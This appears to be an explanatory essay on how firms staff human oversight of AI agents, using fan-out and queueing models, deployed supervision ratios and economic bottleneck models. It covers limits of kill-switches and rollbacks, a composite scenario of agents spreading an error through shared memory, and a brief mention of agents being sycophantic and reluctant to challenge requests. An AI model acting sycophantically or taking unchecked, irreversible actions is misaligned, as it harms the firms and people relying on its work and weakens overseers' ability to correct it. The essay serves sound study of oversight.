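# Human Oversight of AI Agents in Firms: How Many People Are Needed and Whether More People Help

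## What it means for people to oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or code editor, without a person directing each step. Human oversight is the work of telling agents what to do, watching them or checking their output, and answering for the results. In the 1970s, engineers were already studying how one operator could supervise a partly autonomous machine. Oversight now affects how many people a firm employs, because a firm can start far more agents than its staff can look after.

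In a 2025 example from Microsoft's own staff, data scientist Alex Farach used three agents on one large project. One collected new research online every day, another helped with the statistics, and a third drafted briefs that helped him connect the findings. Microsoft says the agents brought him up to speed faster and cut the time he spent on code. But Microsoft sells agents and reports no test of whether the briefs were right, so the example shows how one person can work with several agents but is weak evidence that the arrangement works.

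### The jobs inside oversight

Farach's part contains at least six jobs, and a firm can give them to different people or leave some undone.

Someone has to set the goal, which in his case means deciding what research counts as relevant and what question the statistics should answer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that handing work to an agent means transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up the task. Setting the goal takes more work when success is a matter of taste, as in logo design, because a person has to keep saying what they want, whereas they need to state an objective criterion only once.

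People can oversee an AI agent by approving its actions beforehand or checking its results afterward. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes a demonstration of Operator, an OpenAI agent that made dinner reservations and bought concert tickets but gave control back to the user for login credentials and payment details. It also reports that Goldman Sachs uses human "checkers" on finished work, especially in sensitive workflows. Whether a firm should have people review an action before or after it happens depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one outside the firm, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. A reviewer who finds a mistake the next morning can still correct the draft, but is too late to prevent the deletion.

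People also handle exceptions, the cases that an agent cannot settle or that the firm does not want it to settle. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets out a division of labour in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high-risk situations and cases that need contextual judgement. This arrangement relies on something recognising that a case is exceptional, because an agent that mistakes a hard case for a routine one will not refer it to a person.

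Stopping the system is a separate power, and a person may formally have it without being able to use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may fail with agents in novel situations, and that a rollback may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Speed adds to the problem because several agents and their sub-agents can interact faster than a person can follow.

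The last job is to answer for the outcome. The person who does this may do none of the other jobs, as when a manager signs off on work she never read, and someone who checks the work carefully may have no liability for it. When a firm says that a human oversees its agents, it is therefore useful to ask which of these jobs that person does.

Research has covered some of these jobs more than others. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, scholars treat reviewing outputs as the key to overseeing any AI system. Most empirical studies are controlled and use largely artificial verification tasks, and much of the other research is conceptual. So there is much more evidence on whether a person can spot a wrong answer than on how people at work set goals for agents, handle their exceptions or decide to shut them off.

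### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussions of oversight describe the person as either "in the loop" or "on the loop." An agent with a human in the loop waits for that person's approval before acting, while an agent with a human on the loop acts without waiting, and the person watches and can intervene.

Both descend from the engineering of remote-controlled machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, focusing on what they called supervisory control. Under direct control, the operator makes every movement, whereas under supervisory control the machine's own computer runs it for short periods and in restricted conditions while the operator monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprogrammes it. In one experimental system at MIT from the same period,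 an operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut by recording the positions and setting the strength of the grip. The computer then repeated the turn and the pull until the resistance dropped, which showed that the nut was free. The operator could seize the control stick or press a stop button at any moment. Farach's relation to his agents is recognisably the same, although they do very different work.

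*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the terms more strictly, by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the output cannot take effect without their endorsement, however routine that endorsement has become. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default and they can only prevent, modify or override it. By this test, a clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading is in the loop, while an attentive engineer who watches a dashboard, ready to switch the system off, is on the loop.

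Customer service offers a clear example of the on-the-loop arrangement. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes a Salesforce product in which AI agents conduct whole conversations with customers. A supervisor can read the live transcripts, follow flags that mark a customer's mood, and transfer a chat to a human colleague. The product does not escalate chats automatically, so if one goes wrong while the supervisor is reading another, it continues.

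The clicking clerk shows why the labels are a poor guide to how much control a person has. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues this at length. Its history of the terms separates a loop that gives a person information from one that gives a person control. Earlier engineers kept this distinction, but talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop tends to blur it. Usage also varies between papers. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System* reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively, though such systems would often count as on the loop under the causal test. Anyone comparing two studies of "human-in-the-loop" agents therefore has to check what the person could do in each.

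Firms appear to be moving from having people approve AI agents' actions towards having people watch them. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move people onto the loop as confidence grew. One, from the energy industry, wanted to see "how we can incrementally release the human". An interviewee in defence surveillance was an exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do. These interviews show what practitioners expect, not how many firms have made the change.

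*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to risk and reversibility, and supplement them with monitoring, batch reviews and help from other AI systems. Approval requirements would relax only as an agent proved reliable.

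How long an agent can work unaided can be measured in clock time or in the time a skilled person would need for the same task. Clock time depends on the speed of the model and its tools, so the human time is a better guide to how much labour the agent replaces. It has to be reported with a success rate, because if an agent completes a day's work correctly only half the time, a person still has to find out which results are wrong. Tomašev and colleagues allow for delegated tasks that last anywhere from an instant to several weeks, but this range describes what people might delegate, not what agents have been shown to complete reliably.

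A high volume of tasks raises the same difficulty even when each task is short. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthony Moisant, chief information and security officer of the job-listings service Indeed, finds it challenging to keep people in the loop at the scale of 645 million job seekers and 3.5 million employers. He suggests constantly testing whether the results match the desired outcomes. This shifts human effort from individual decisions to the process that produces them.

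### A thin layer of people

A firm organized this way has a thin layer of people, meaning a small group who direct, check and answer for a much larger volume of agent work. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) recalled a job advertisement from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for one person who would use agents to do work that once took a whole think tank. Cowen thought this was probably feasible already. The advertisement describes a goal, though, and the person hired may not achieve it.

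*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes human oversight of AI agents as a "sandwich". Directors at the top turn a vague intention into workable constraints and watch for agents drifting away from it. Agents in the middle carry out the work at low cost. Experts at the bottom, called liability underwriters, audit the output, look for hidden risks and take on the liability for the company. Agents can complete easily checked work on their own, but work that is hard to check counts as productive only after the experts have filtered it. Catalini and colleagues call these experts a "shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans", partly because automating junior work removes the training that produces future checkers.

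One view of that layer is that it is a bottleneck, because agents could produce far more but human attention grows slowly. *Regulating AI Agents* comes close to this view when it observes that oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main selling point of agents, their ability to operate autonomously. Cowen said "The human bottlenecks are slow" when discussing how long institutions will take to rebuild themselves around AI.

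On the other reading, the layer is a residual control point where raw output becomes something a customer can rely on. Removing the people would then increase the volume of work but lower its value. Catalini and colleagues support both readings. They argue that human capacity to verify is the binding constraint on growth, and that verification is itself a production technology, since a company should want to maximise the output it can stand behind. Their argument rests on a theoretical model of the costs of automating and verifying, and firm-level data have not yet settled it.

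An invented example shows how the readings fit together. Suppose a firm's agents produce 1,000 reports a month and its experts can properly check 200. If the firm doubles the number of agents, it has 2,000 reports and still only 200 checked, so the checked share falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The experts are plainly a bottleneck, but dismissing them would leave the firm with 2,000 reports of unknown quality. Which reading matters more depends on what an unchecked report is worth. If nearly all of them are right and errors do little harm, the experts mostly cause delay, but if one bad report in fifty can lose the firm a client, much of the value lies in their check.

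### Counting agents and counting subordinates

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposes the "human-agent ratio" as a new metric to help managers decide how many agents a role or task needs and how many people should guide them. If each person has too few agents, the firm misses out on efficiencies, while too many agents overwhelm people's capacity for judgement and create business risk and burnout. Microsoft expects the right balance to differ by task, so it sets no target and leaves managers to find the ratio themselves.

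Farach's supervision ratio, the number of agents running per supervising person, was three. It is hard to judge his workload from that number alone, because thirty agents whose output a person samples once a week may need less attention than three that stop for permission every few minutes. To interpret the ratio, one also needs to know which of the jobs of oversight the person is doing and how carefully.

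A similar but older limit in management research is the span of control, the number of workers a manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to agents and ask how many a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The research they draw on found no single number that suits all human teams. The best span depends on the goal, the domain and how much an organisation values reliability over cost, so critical work justifies closer and more expensive supervision than routine work does.

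A good employee may object to a foolish instruction, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, because of sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions. Supervisors of agents therefore have to catch some of their own mistakes that a human team would have caught, so a manager who copes well with ten people may not cope as well with ten agents. Agents may need less of a manager's time in other respects, since they don't need career discussions, for example, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

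### Better tasks and better firms

Writers on human oversight often confuse the question of whether a person improves the result of one task with the question of whether a firm with more people does better.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents working with a human in the loop outperformed fully autonomous ones. Besides fixing errors, people in such systems provide preferences and context that the agent lacks, and they adjust when the requirements change halfway through. Human involvement does not always help, though. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that "not all humans are trustworthy", and a poor reviewer can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

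Measuring how oversight affects a firm requires comparing whole companies, and it is easy to confuse the effect of oversight with other differences between them. Microsoft reports that 71 per cent of leaders at what it calls Frontier Firms say their company is thriving, against 39 per cent of workers globally. But leaders and workers may judge the same company differently. Microsoft also chose Frontier Firms by how widely they deploy AI and how much they believe in it, not by how many people they keep around each agent. A prosperous firm may have more money to spend on agents. The figures therefore don't show whether having more people per agent helps or hurts a firm.

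Adding up the improvements that reviewers make to agents' work does not show whether a firm benefits from having more people. A reviewer may improve every document she reads and still cost the firm more than the improvements are worth, or delay the good documents while she corrects the bad ones. A firm that keeps more people may also do better because they win customers or think of new products, even if their checking of agents adds nothing.

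## How many agents one person can supervise

Alex Farach worked with three agents at Microsoft. The number of additional agents he could have supervised depends on how long each agent runs usefully without him and how much attention it needs when it stops. Robotics researchers combined these two quantities into fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can keep busy.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock. The user can ignore it while it moves but has to redirect it once it stops. Suppose it runs alone for 27 minutes and takes 3 minutes to redirect. It then uses 3 minutes of the person's time in every 30, or a tenth, so ten such robots would fill that time completely. The general formula is:

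Fan-out = (time running alone + attention time) ÷ attention time

For an AI agent, attention time includes reading the output, deciding whether it is right and writing the next instruction. An agent that runs for 57 minutes and still needs only 3 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 20. But an agent that works for longer usually leaves more to check. If attention time rises to 6 minutes, fan-out is 63 ÷ 6, or about 10, and the longer run lets the supervisor handle almost no additional agents. Fan-out rises only when each unit of the agent's work needs less attention.

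Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run by itself for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than this saves. They also point out that slowing a robot down lets its user neglect it for longer. Similarly, an agent that takes two hours to do one hour's work has a higher fan-out but produces no more, so a firm that compares agents by fan-out also has to compare how much work they finish.

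### Waiting for the supervisor

The formula assumes that each agent stops just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. In practice two or three often stop together, and all but one have to wait. The standard engineering model of this problem is the machine-repairman queue, in which one repairer looks after several machines that break down at random. Suppose each agent runs alone for an average of 27 minutes and then needs an average of 3 minutes of attention, with both times exponentially distributed. An agent that has just started is then as likely to stop in the next minute as one that has been running for an hour, so many runs are short and a few are very long.

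With N agents and one supervisor, the share of the time in which no agent needs her is:

p₀ = 1 ÷ Σ [N! ÷ (N − k)!] × (3 ÷ 27)ᵏ

The sum runs over k, the number of agents that have stopped, from 0 to N. For ten agents p₀ is 0.168, so the supervisor is busy 83 per cent of the time. Each request takes her 3 minutes, so she handles 0.277 requests a minute, and each agent gets a turn every 36 minutes. The agent spends 30 of those minutes running or receiving attention and the other 6 waiting.

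| Agents | Average wait per request | Supervisor busy | Share of time each agent runs | Agents running on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 minutes | 48% | 86% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 6.1 minutes | 83% | 75% | 7.5 |
| 20 | 30 minutes | over 99% | 45% | 9.0 |

Going from ten agents to twenty raises the average number running by only 1.5. That average can never exceed nine, because each agent needs 3 minutes of the supervisor's time for every 27 minutes it runs. (The formula's answer of ten also counts the agent she is attending to.) A firm might still start all twenty, since a waiting agent usually costs little. But its supervisor would then have no spare time to check a doubtful result more carefully, and an urgent request could wait half an hour.

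These figures depend on the assumption of randomness. If every run lasted exactly 27 minutes, every check took exactly 3 minutes and the supervisor staggered the starts, ten agents would never wait. The waits would be longer than in the table if requests arrived in bursts, for instance because one broken database stopped every agent at once.

Firms can shorten the waits by pooling supervisors. When two people each look after their own ten agents, one sometimes has a queue while the other has nothing to do. If both take the next request from any of the twenty agents, the average wait falls from 6.1 minutes to 4.2. With four people sharing forty agents, still ten per person, it falls to 2.9.

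However, a supervisor who picks up a colleague's agent must first find out what it was doing. In the two-person case, an extra 20 seconds on each 3-minute request is enough to cancel the gain in agent work. Pooling therefore suits short, similar requests better than a long research project whose history only one person knows.

### Tests of the equation

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having people steer simulated robots through mazes to find targets. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off it and kept trying, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles within sensor range. Each participant had 18 robots, deliberately more than anyone could use. Fan-out was the average number that were active. In mazes with 35 per cent obstacles, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots active, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planners. In mazes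 with 22 per cent obstacles, they kept 9.1 planners active. With the same controls, fan-out therefore ranged from 1.5 to 9.1, depending on the robot and the maze.

Olsen and Wood could not observe how long people spent thinking about each robot, so they estimated this attention time by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the measured fan-out. The controls were identical for all three types of robot, so they argued that the attention time should also be the same if the equation held. In these first two tests it was, within statistical error. This supports the equation only indirectly, because the attention times were calculated from the equation itself.

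The equation worked less well when the researchers varied the robots' speed. Slowing the bouncing robots from the fastest setting to the slowest raised fan-out from 1.6 to 4.4, but inferred attention per interaction also rose, from 2.5 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to two tasks that grow with the number of robots. Before solving a robot's problem and giving the command, the person has to scan all the robots to decide which needs help next, then recall what that one was trying to do. In the earlier example, if supervising more agents raised attention time from 3 minutes to 4, fan-out would fall from 10 to just under 8.

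Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting a robot run unaided and timing it until it failed. The results were far too high, because in practice people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to handle the situation. A test of how long an AI agent can work unaided may likewise overstate how long a firm's staff will be willing to leave it alone.

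Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the fan-out measure also assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next and false alarms never interrupt. Crandall and Cummings (2007) modelled teams in which each robot has an independent task, so their model leaves out the work of coordinating the robots.

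Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of West Florida, found the older models too optimistic. Perkins attributes this to neglect time, which conflates what the robot can do with how the person allocates attention, and measures the two separately. The robot's capability sets a potential fan-out, an upper limit under ideal conditions, and the actual fan-out depends on how well the person's pattern of attention matches that capability. In three successive experiments, this model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones. Making robots more autonomous did not by itself let a person supervise more of them.

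The dissertation also covers people who command robots in groups. The older models cannot represent this because they assume a person deals with one robot at a time. Perkins found that large teams need group control, but that it reduces observability and directability, the operator's ability to see what an individual robot is doing and to redirect it. A manager who runs fifty agents from one dashboard has a supervision ratio of fifty, but may know very little about any one of them.

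### Ratios in deployed systems

One person can support dozens of robotaxis when the job is only to answer requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants do not monitor the vehicles continuously. The driving software sends them a request when it needs information, and it can use or reject their advice.

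The 70 assistants are those on shift at any one time. Covering all 168 hours of a week with people who each work 40 would take nearly 300 assistants, or about one for every ten vehicles, before allowing for holidays or sickness. Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride accounts for less than two minutes of assistants' time, including time spent waiting for requests.

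Calculating a fan-out from the figure of 43 would require knowing how often vehicles ask for help and how long each request takes. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies how often humans intervene. Markey says in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that none of them disclosed it. The figure therefore describes how Waymo staffs its service, and nobody outside the company can tell how close its assistants are to their limit.

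The measured number of agents per person is much lower for coding agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. While at least one agent was active, the heaviest user had an average of 2.3 main agents running, or 2.7 counting the subagents they launched. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 main agents.

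To keep even 2.3 agents working, the heaviest user wrote detailed plans and instructions for verifying the work, which sometimes let agents run for one to three hours or more. He often had more than ten terminal windows open. The queue would lead us to expect this gap between open windows and working agents, although some of the windows may have held finished work.

He also had the largest estimated time saving, about 12 times on the tasks he gave to agents, compared with 2 to 6 times for his colleagues. METR treats these estimates as soft upper bounds on the real gain and does not claim that running more agents caused the difference. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and people may give agents low-value work that they would otherwise have skipped. The sample is also narrow, with only seven people from one research organisation, and the figures show how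 many agents they chose to run, which may be fewer than they could have managed.

A software project four months later had a far higher ratio of agents to people. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and it had about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator converted it to Rust in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude, so one engineer had 64 agents to supervise.

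Jarred Sumner oversaw 64 agents by reading samples of their code rather than supervising each agent individually. Reading all of the new code, about a million lines, in 11 days would have meant reading about 64 lines a minute, day and night. He left most of the line-by-line checking to agents and to a test suite with more than a million checks. While the agents were fixing compiler errors, half of the 64 were reviewers that looked for faults in the others' work.

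When something went wrong, Sumner changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work. He edited the workflow once to forbid those commands, and the change applied to every agent. Fixes like this can reduce the attention each piece of work needs enough for one person to supervise so many agents.

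The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the tests could run on either version, and Sumner had spent about three hours settling translation rules with Claude before any agent wrote code. Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions (faults absent from the old one), and the team has since fixed them all. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model. His account shows that one expert can direct 64 agents on a task with an exact specification and thorough tests, which most office work lacks.

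Market research reports even higher ratios because it counts agents differently. *144 AI Agents Per Human Employee* (Agrawal, 2026) reports that ratio for mid-sized firms that have built their own agent systems, and 59 to one for small businesses. Agrawal, whose firm Techaisle did the research, says that these are leading-edge companies and that the 144 agents are not permanent. The count covers every short-lived agent that a firm starts over a typical operating period, including those that do one task and disappear. For example, a firm taking on a new business customer might start five agents, including one to verify the company and another to provide its software licences.

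The average number of agents running at once equals the number started per minute multiplied by how many minutes each one runs. Agrawal does not specify the length of the operating period, but if it were an eight-hour day and each agent ran for two minutes, 144 agents per employee would mean an average of 0.6 per employee running at once. The ratio is also a misleading guide to supervision because it counts every employee, whether or not they oversee agents, so a firm could report 144 to one even if nobody checked the agents' work.

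### The supervisor's mental load

In the queueing model, a minute of attention counts the same at the end of the day as at the start. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers about "AI brain fry", defined as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14 per cent said they had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026).

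The kind of oversight matters as well as the number of agents. Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting text that a model had written, expended 14 per cent more mental effort and had 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Fortune's example of work that needs less oversight is an agent completing administrative tasks. Among workers with brain fry, 34 per cent intended to leave their jobs, against 25 per cent of the rest. ITPro reports that brain fry affected 26 per cent of workers in marketing, 18 per cent in software development and about 9 per cent of managers and leaders.

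Because these are self-reported survey answers, they cannot establish that oversight caused the fatigue. People who oversee many agents may also have more demanding jobs or longer hours. The survey also does not identify the number of agents at which strain begins. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises on the future of work, told The Irish Times that he had heard people say engineers should use ten agents at once, but that he had learnt to run no more than two or three. His limit reflects one person's experience, though it is close to the average for METR's heaviest user.

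If tired supervisors take longer over each request, attention time rises during the day and fan-out falls. If they instead keep up the pace by reading less, measured fan-out stays the same but they may miss more errors, and a firm that tracks only the number of agents per person would not notice.

### Whether unaided oversight must fail

Some writers argue that human oversight without technical help is bound to fail, however well a firm organises it. They base this on the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. For instance, a heater cannot keep a room at 20 degrees through a hot summer because it cannot cool the air.

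*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the law of requisite variety to AI agents. It argues that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy, while the variety a human mind can handle is fixed, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". It proposes amplifying human capacity with automated triage, summaries and AI supervisors until the variety a person can handle, multiplied by the gain from these aids, at least equals the agents' peak variety.

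The mathematics they offer does not prove this. Their first condition for adequate oversight is:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H(A) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A | O) is how unpredictable the agents' behaviour remains once one knows what the overseer does. The right-hand side is the standard definition of mutual information, which measures how much knowing either the agents' behaviour or the overseer's reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information can never exceed H(O), so the condition holds for every possible overseer, including one who does nothing.

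The paper's second condition is that human variety times the gain must match agent variety. This condition could fail in practice, but testing it would require measuring a person's responses and an agent's behaviour in the same unit. The paper's three empirical studies classify recorded failures, available tools and public deployments, so they do not provide that measurement.

An agent can get an invoice wrong in thousands of ways, but a clerk can deal with nearly all of them by sending it back, and a stop button covers even more cases. The variety of possible errors may therefore matter less than the variety of responses they require. These crude responses are inadequate when an action is irreversible or when stopping the agents throws away valuable work. Someone also still has to recognise that the invoice is wrong, and the attention this takes limits how many agents one person can supervise.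 A person with three agents may be well within that limit.

Telukunta and colleagues are more convincing on how agents affect one another. The queueing example assumes that agents stop independently, but agents that share memory or tools may not. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so a firm that makes it very easy to launch agents can add interactions much faster than it adds supervisors.

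Many agents can need a supervisor's attention at the same time. In one composite scenario, based on types of failure that have occurred separately, an agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a shared memory. Other agents act on the record by locking accounts and quarantining devices, and the human staff receive thousands of individually plausible tickets. A supervisor who is busy only half the time on an ordinary day would still be overwhelmed, because she can't use her spare hours from other days to handle them.

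## How human review limits a firm's output

A supervisor who can keep ten agents busy also has to check what they produce. If a firm releases nothing until a person has checked it, faster agents shorten only part of each job, and the time spent checking limits how much the firm can deliver.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a job takes 7 hours to produce and 3 to review. Agents that produce ten times faster cut the 7 hours to 0.7, so the job takes 3.7 hours instead of 10, and the whole process is 2.7 times faster. Infinitely fast agents would still leave 3 hours of review, so the process could never become more than 3.3 times faster. The general formula is:

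Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (review share + production share ÷ production speed-up)

In this example the review share is 0.3 and the production share 0.7.

The calculation assumes that agents produce as much material to review as people did. If agents write longer reports or more code, review takes longer. The table gives the overall speed-up over the original 10-hour job for different review times.

| Production | 1.5 hours of review | 3 hours of review | 6 hours of review |
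|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster | 4.5 times | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Infinitely fast | 6.7 times | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |

If review took 9.3 hours, the firm would gain nothing from agents that write ten times faster. Halving the original review time would help more than making those agents infinitely fast.

These figures describe one job at a time, but an agent can start the next job while the previous one waits for review. At 0.7 hours a job, a single agent finishes about 11 in an eight-hour day, while one person can review fewer than 3. After a five-day week, more than 40 jobs are waiting, and the last will wait over three weeks. A faster agent would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of jobs reviewed.

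The ceiling of 3.3 also assumes that the people who used to produce the work can review it instead. In a team of ten, suppose seven people write and three review. If agents take over the writing and all ten people review, output can rise to 3.3 times its previous level. If the seven writers lack the expertise to review, the other three can check only as much as before, and output doesn't rise. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, includes one case in which labour moves freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones and another in which it doesn't move, which makes the remaining tasks a tighter bottleneck. Most firms probably fall between these two extremes.

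### Weak links and the value of human tasks

Economists call two tasks complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. Writing code and reviewing it are complements if nobody can use the code until someone has reviewed it. The least productive task then limits how much the others can contribute, so economists call it a weak link.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer developed a version of this idea called the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, one failed step can ruin the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to automation. The qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines do not perform.

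Suppose a product needs five tasks and a worker does each to a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The product's quality is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If machines take over four of the tasks and do them to a quality of 0.99, the product's quality rises to 0.86. Improving the worker's remaining task also becomes more valuable. Raising its quality from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added 0.03 to the product's quality before automation and now adds nearly 0.05. The worker also has more time to improve it, because machines do the other four tasks.

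For this reason, Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when automation is partial. They conclude that indices that count how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces. The economist David Autor made a similar point in 2015, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that when some steps become cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. That does not guarantee higher pay for a particular reviewer, since many others may be able to do the same review.

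Review also differs from the other steps in an O-ring model because a reviewer can repair earlier mistakes. The model multiplies the quality of the steps together, so bad work early on reduces the value of careful work later. But a reviewer who can find and fix bad work is worth more when the agents make more mistakes. The model explains why the last human task can become more valuable, but it does not fully describe review.

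The order of tasks also affects how often people must review agents' work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can carry out in an unbroken chain. Suppose agents do three steps out of six. If these alternate with human steps, people have to pick up and understand an agent's work three times, but if they are consecutive, people may have to do so only once. A firm may therefore give an agent a step that a person does better, to keep the chain unbroken. The data fit this prediction, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

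Jones and Tonetti estimate how much economic growth has come from automating additional tasks rather than from improving machines that already do a task. They find that if no more tasks had been automated in US private business after 1950, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023. This suggests that a firm may gain more from agents that take over another stage of the work than from agents that do the same stage faster, though national figures cannot establish this for any one company.

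Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. He points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that a sufficiently general AI could take over the remaining tasks much sooner. The blogger expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, while the fastest scenario in Jones's work reaches 13 per cent. They disagree mostly about how soon AI will do the tasks that people do now. The limit that human review places on a firm's output also depends on this, because it lasts only as long as people have to do the reviewing.

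### What happened at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a report on its own workforce by Nathan Wilmers of MIT, Regina Catipon of the software company Atlassian, and Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. The report draws on internal data and interviews with 17 employees, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

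Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August 2026, interactive agents directed by individual employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in research organisations. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents first overtook people in March 2026, but that count also included autonomous agents, so the March and August figures do not form a single series.

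The meaning of the six-to-one ratio also depends on whether it counts waiting as work. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Claude spends around 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* describes the ratio as a comparison of "active work hours", which suggests that it excludes waiting. If the 80 per cent figure applies to the same sessions, excluding waiting would mean that they were open for about 30 hours for every hour a person worked, while including it would mean that agents were active for only about 1.2 of the six hours. Either way, the ratio counts an hour in which an agent repeatedly fails a test the same as an hour in which it writes a useful program.

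The idle time shows that agents often wait for people, but not that more people would be worth paying for. A waiting agent costs little, so employees have good reason to leave sessions open while they attend meetings or go home. In the earlier queueing example, a supervisor who never left her desk would have to oversee about 45 agents before they ran only a fifth of the time. If she worked ordinary hours, she could see the same idle share with far fewer.

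More direct evidence indicates that human attention is scarce. Inc. Russia reports that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (NDTV). The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, so they do not measure how many hours people spent on this work.

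Employees also spent about 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Inc. Russia attributes part of the increase to the company growing to more than 3,500 people and hiring non-technical staff. But meeting time rose by 16 per cent even among technical staff who do not manage others. Some of the time that agents save on routine work may therefore go into agreeing on what to do.

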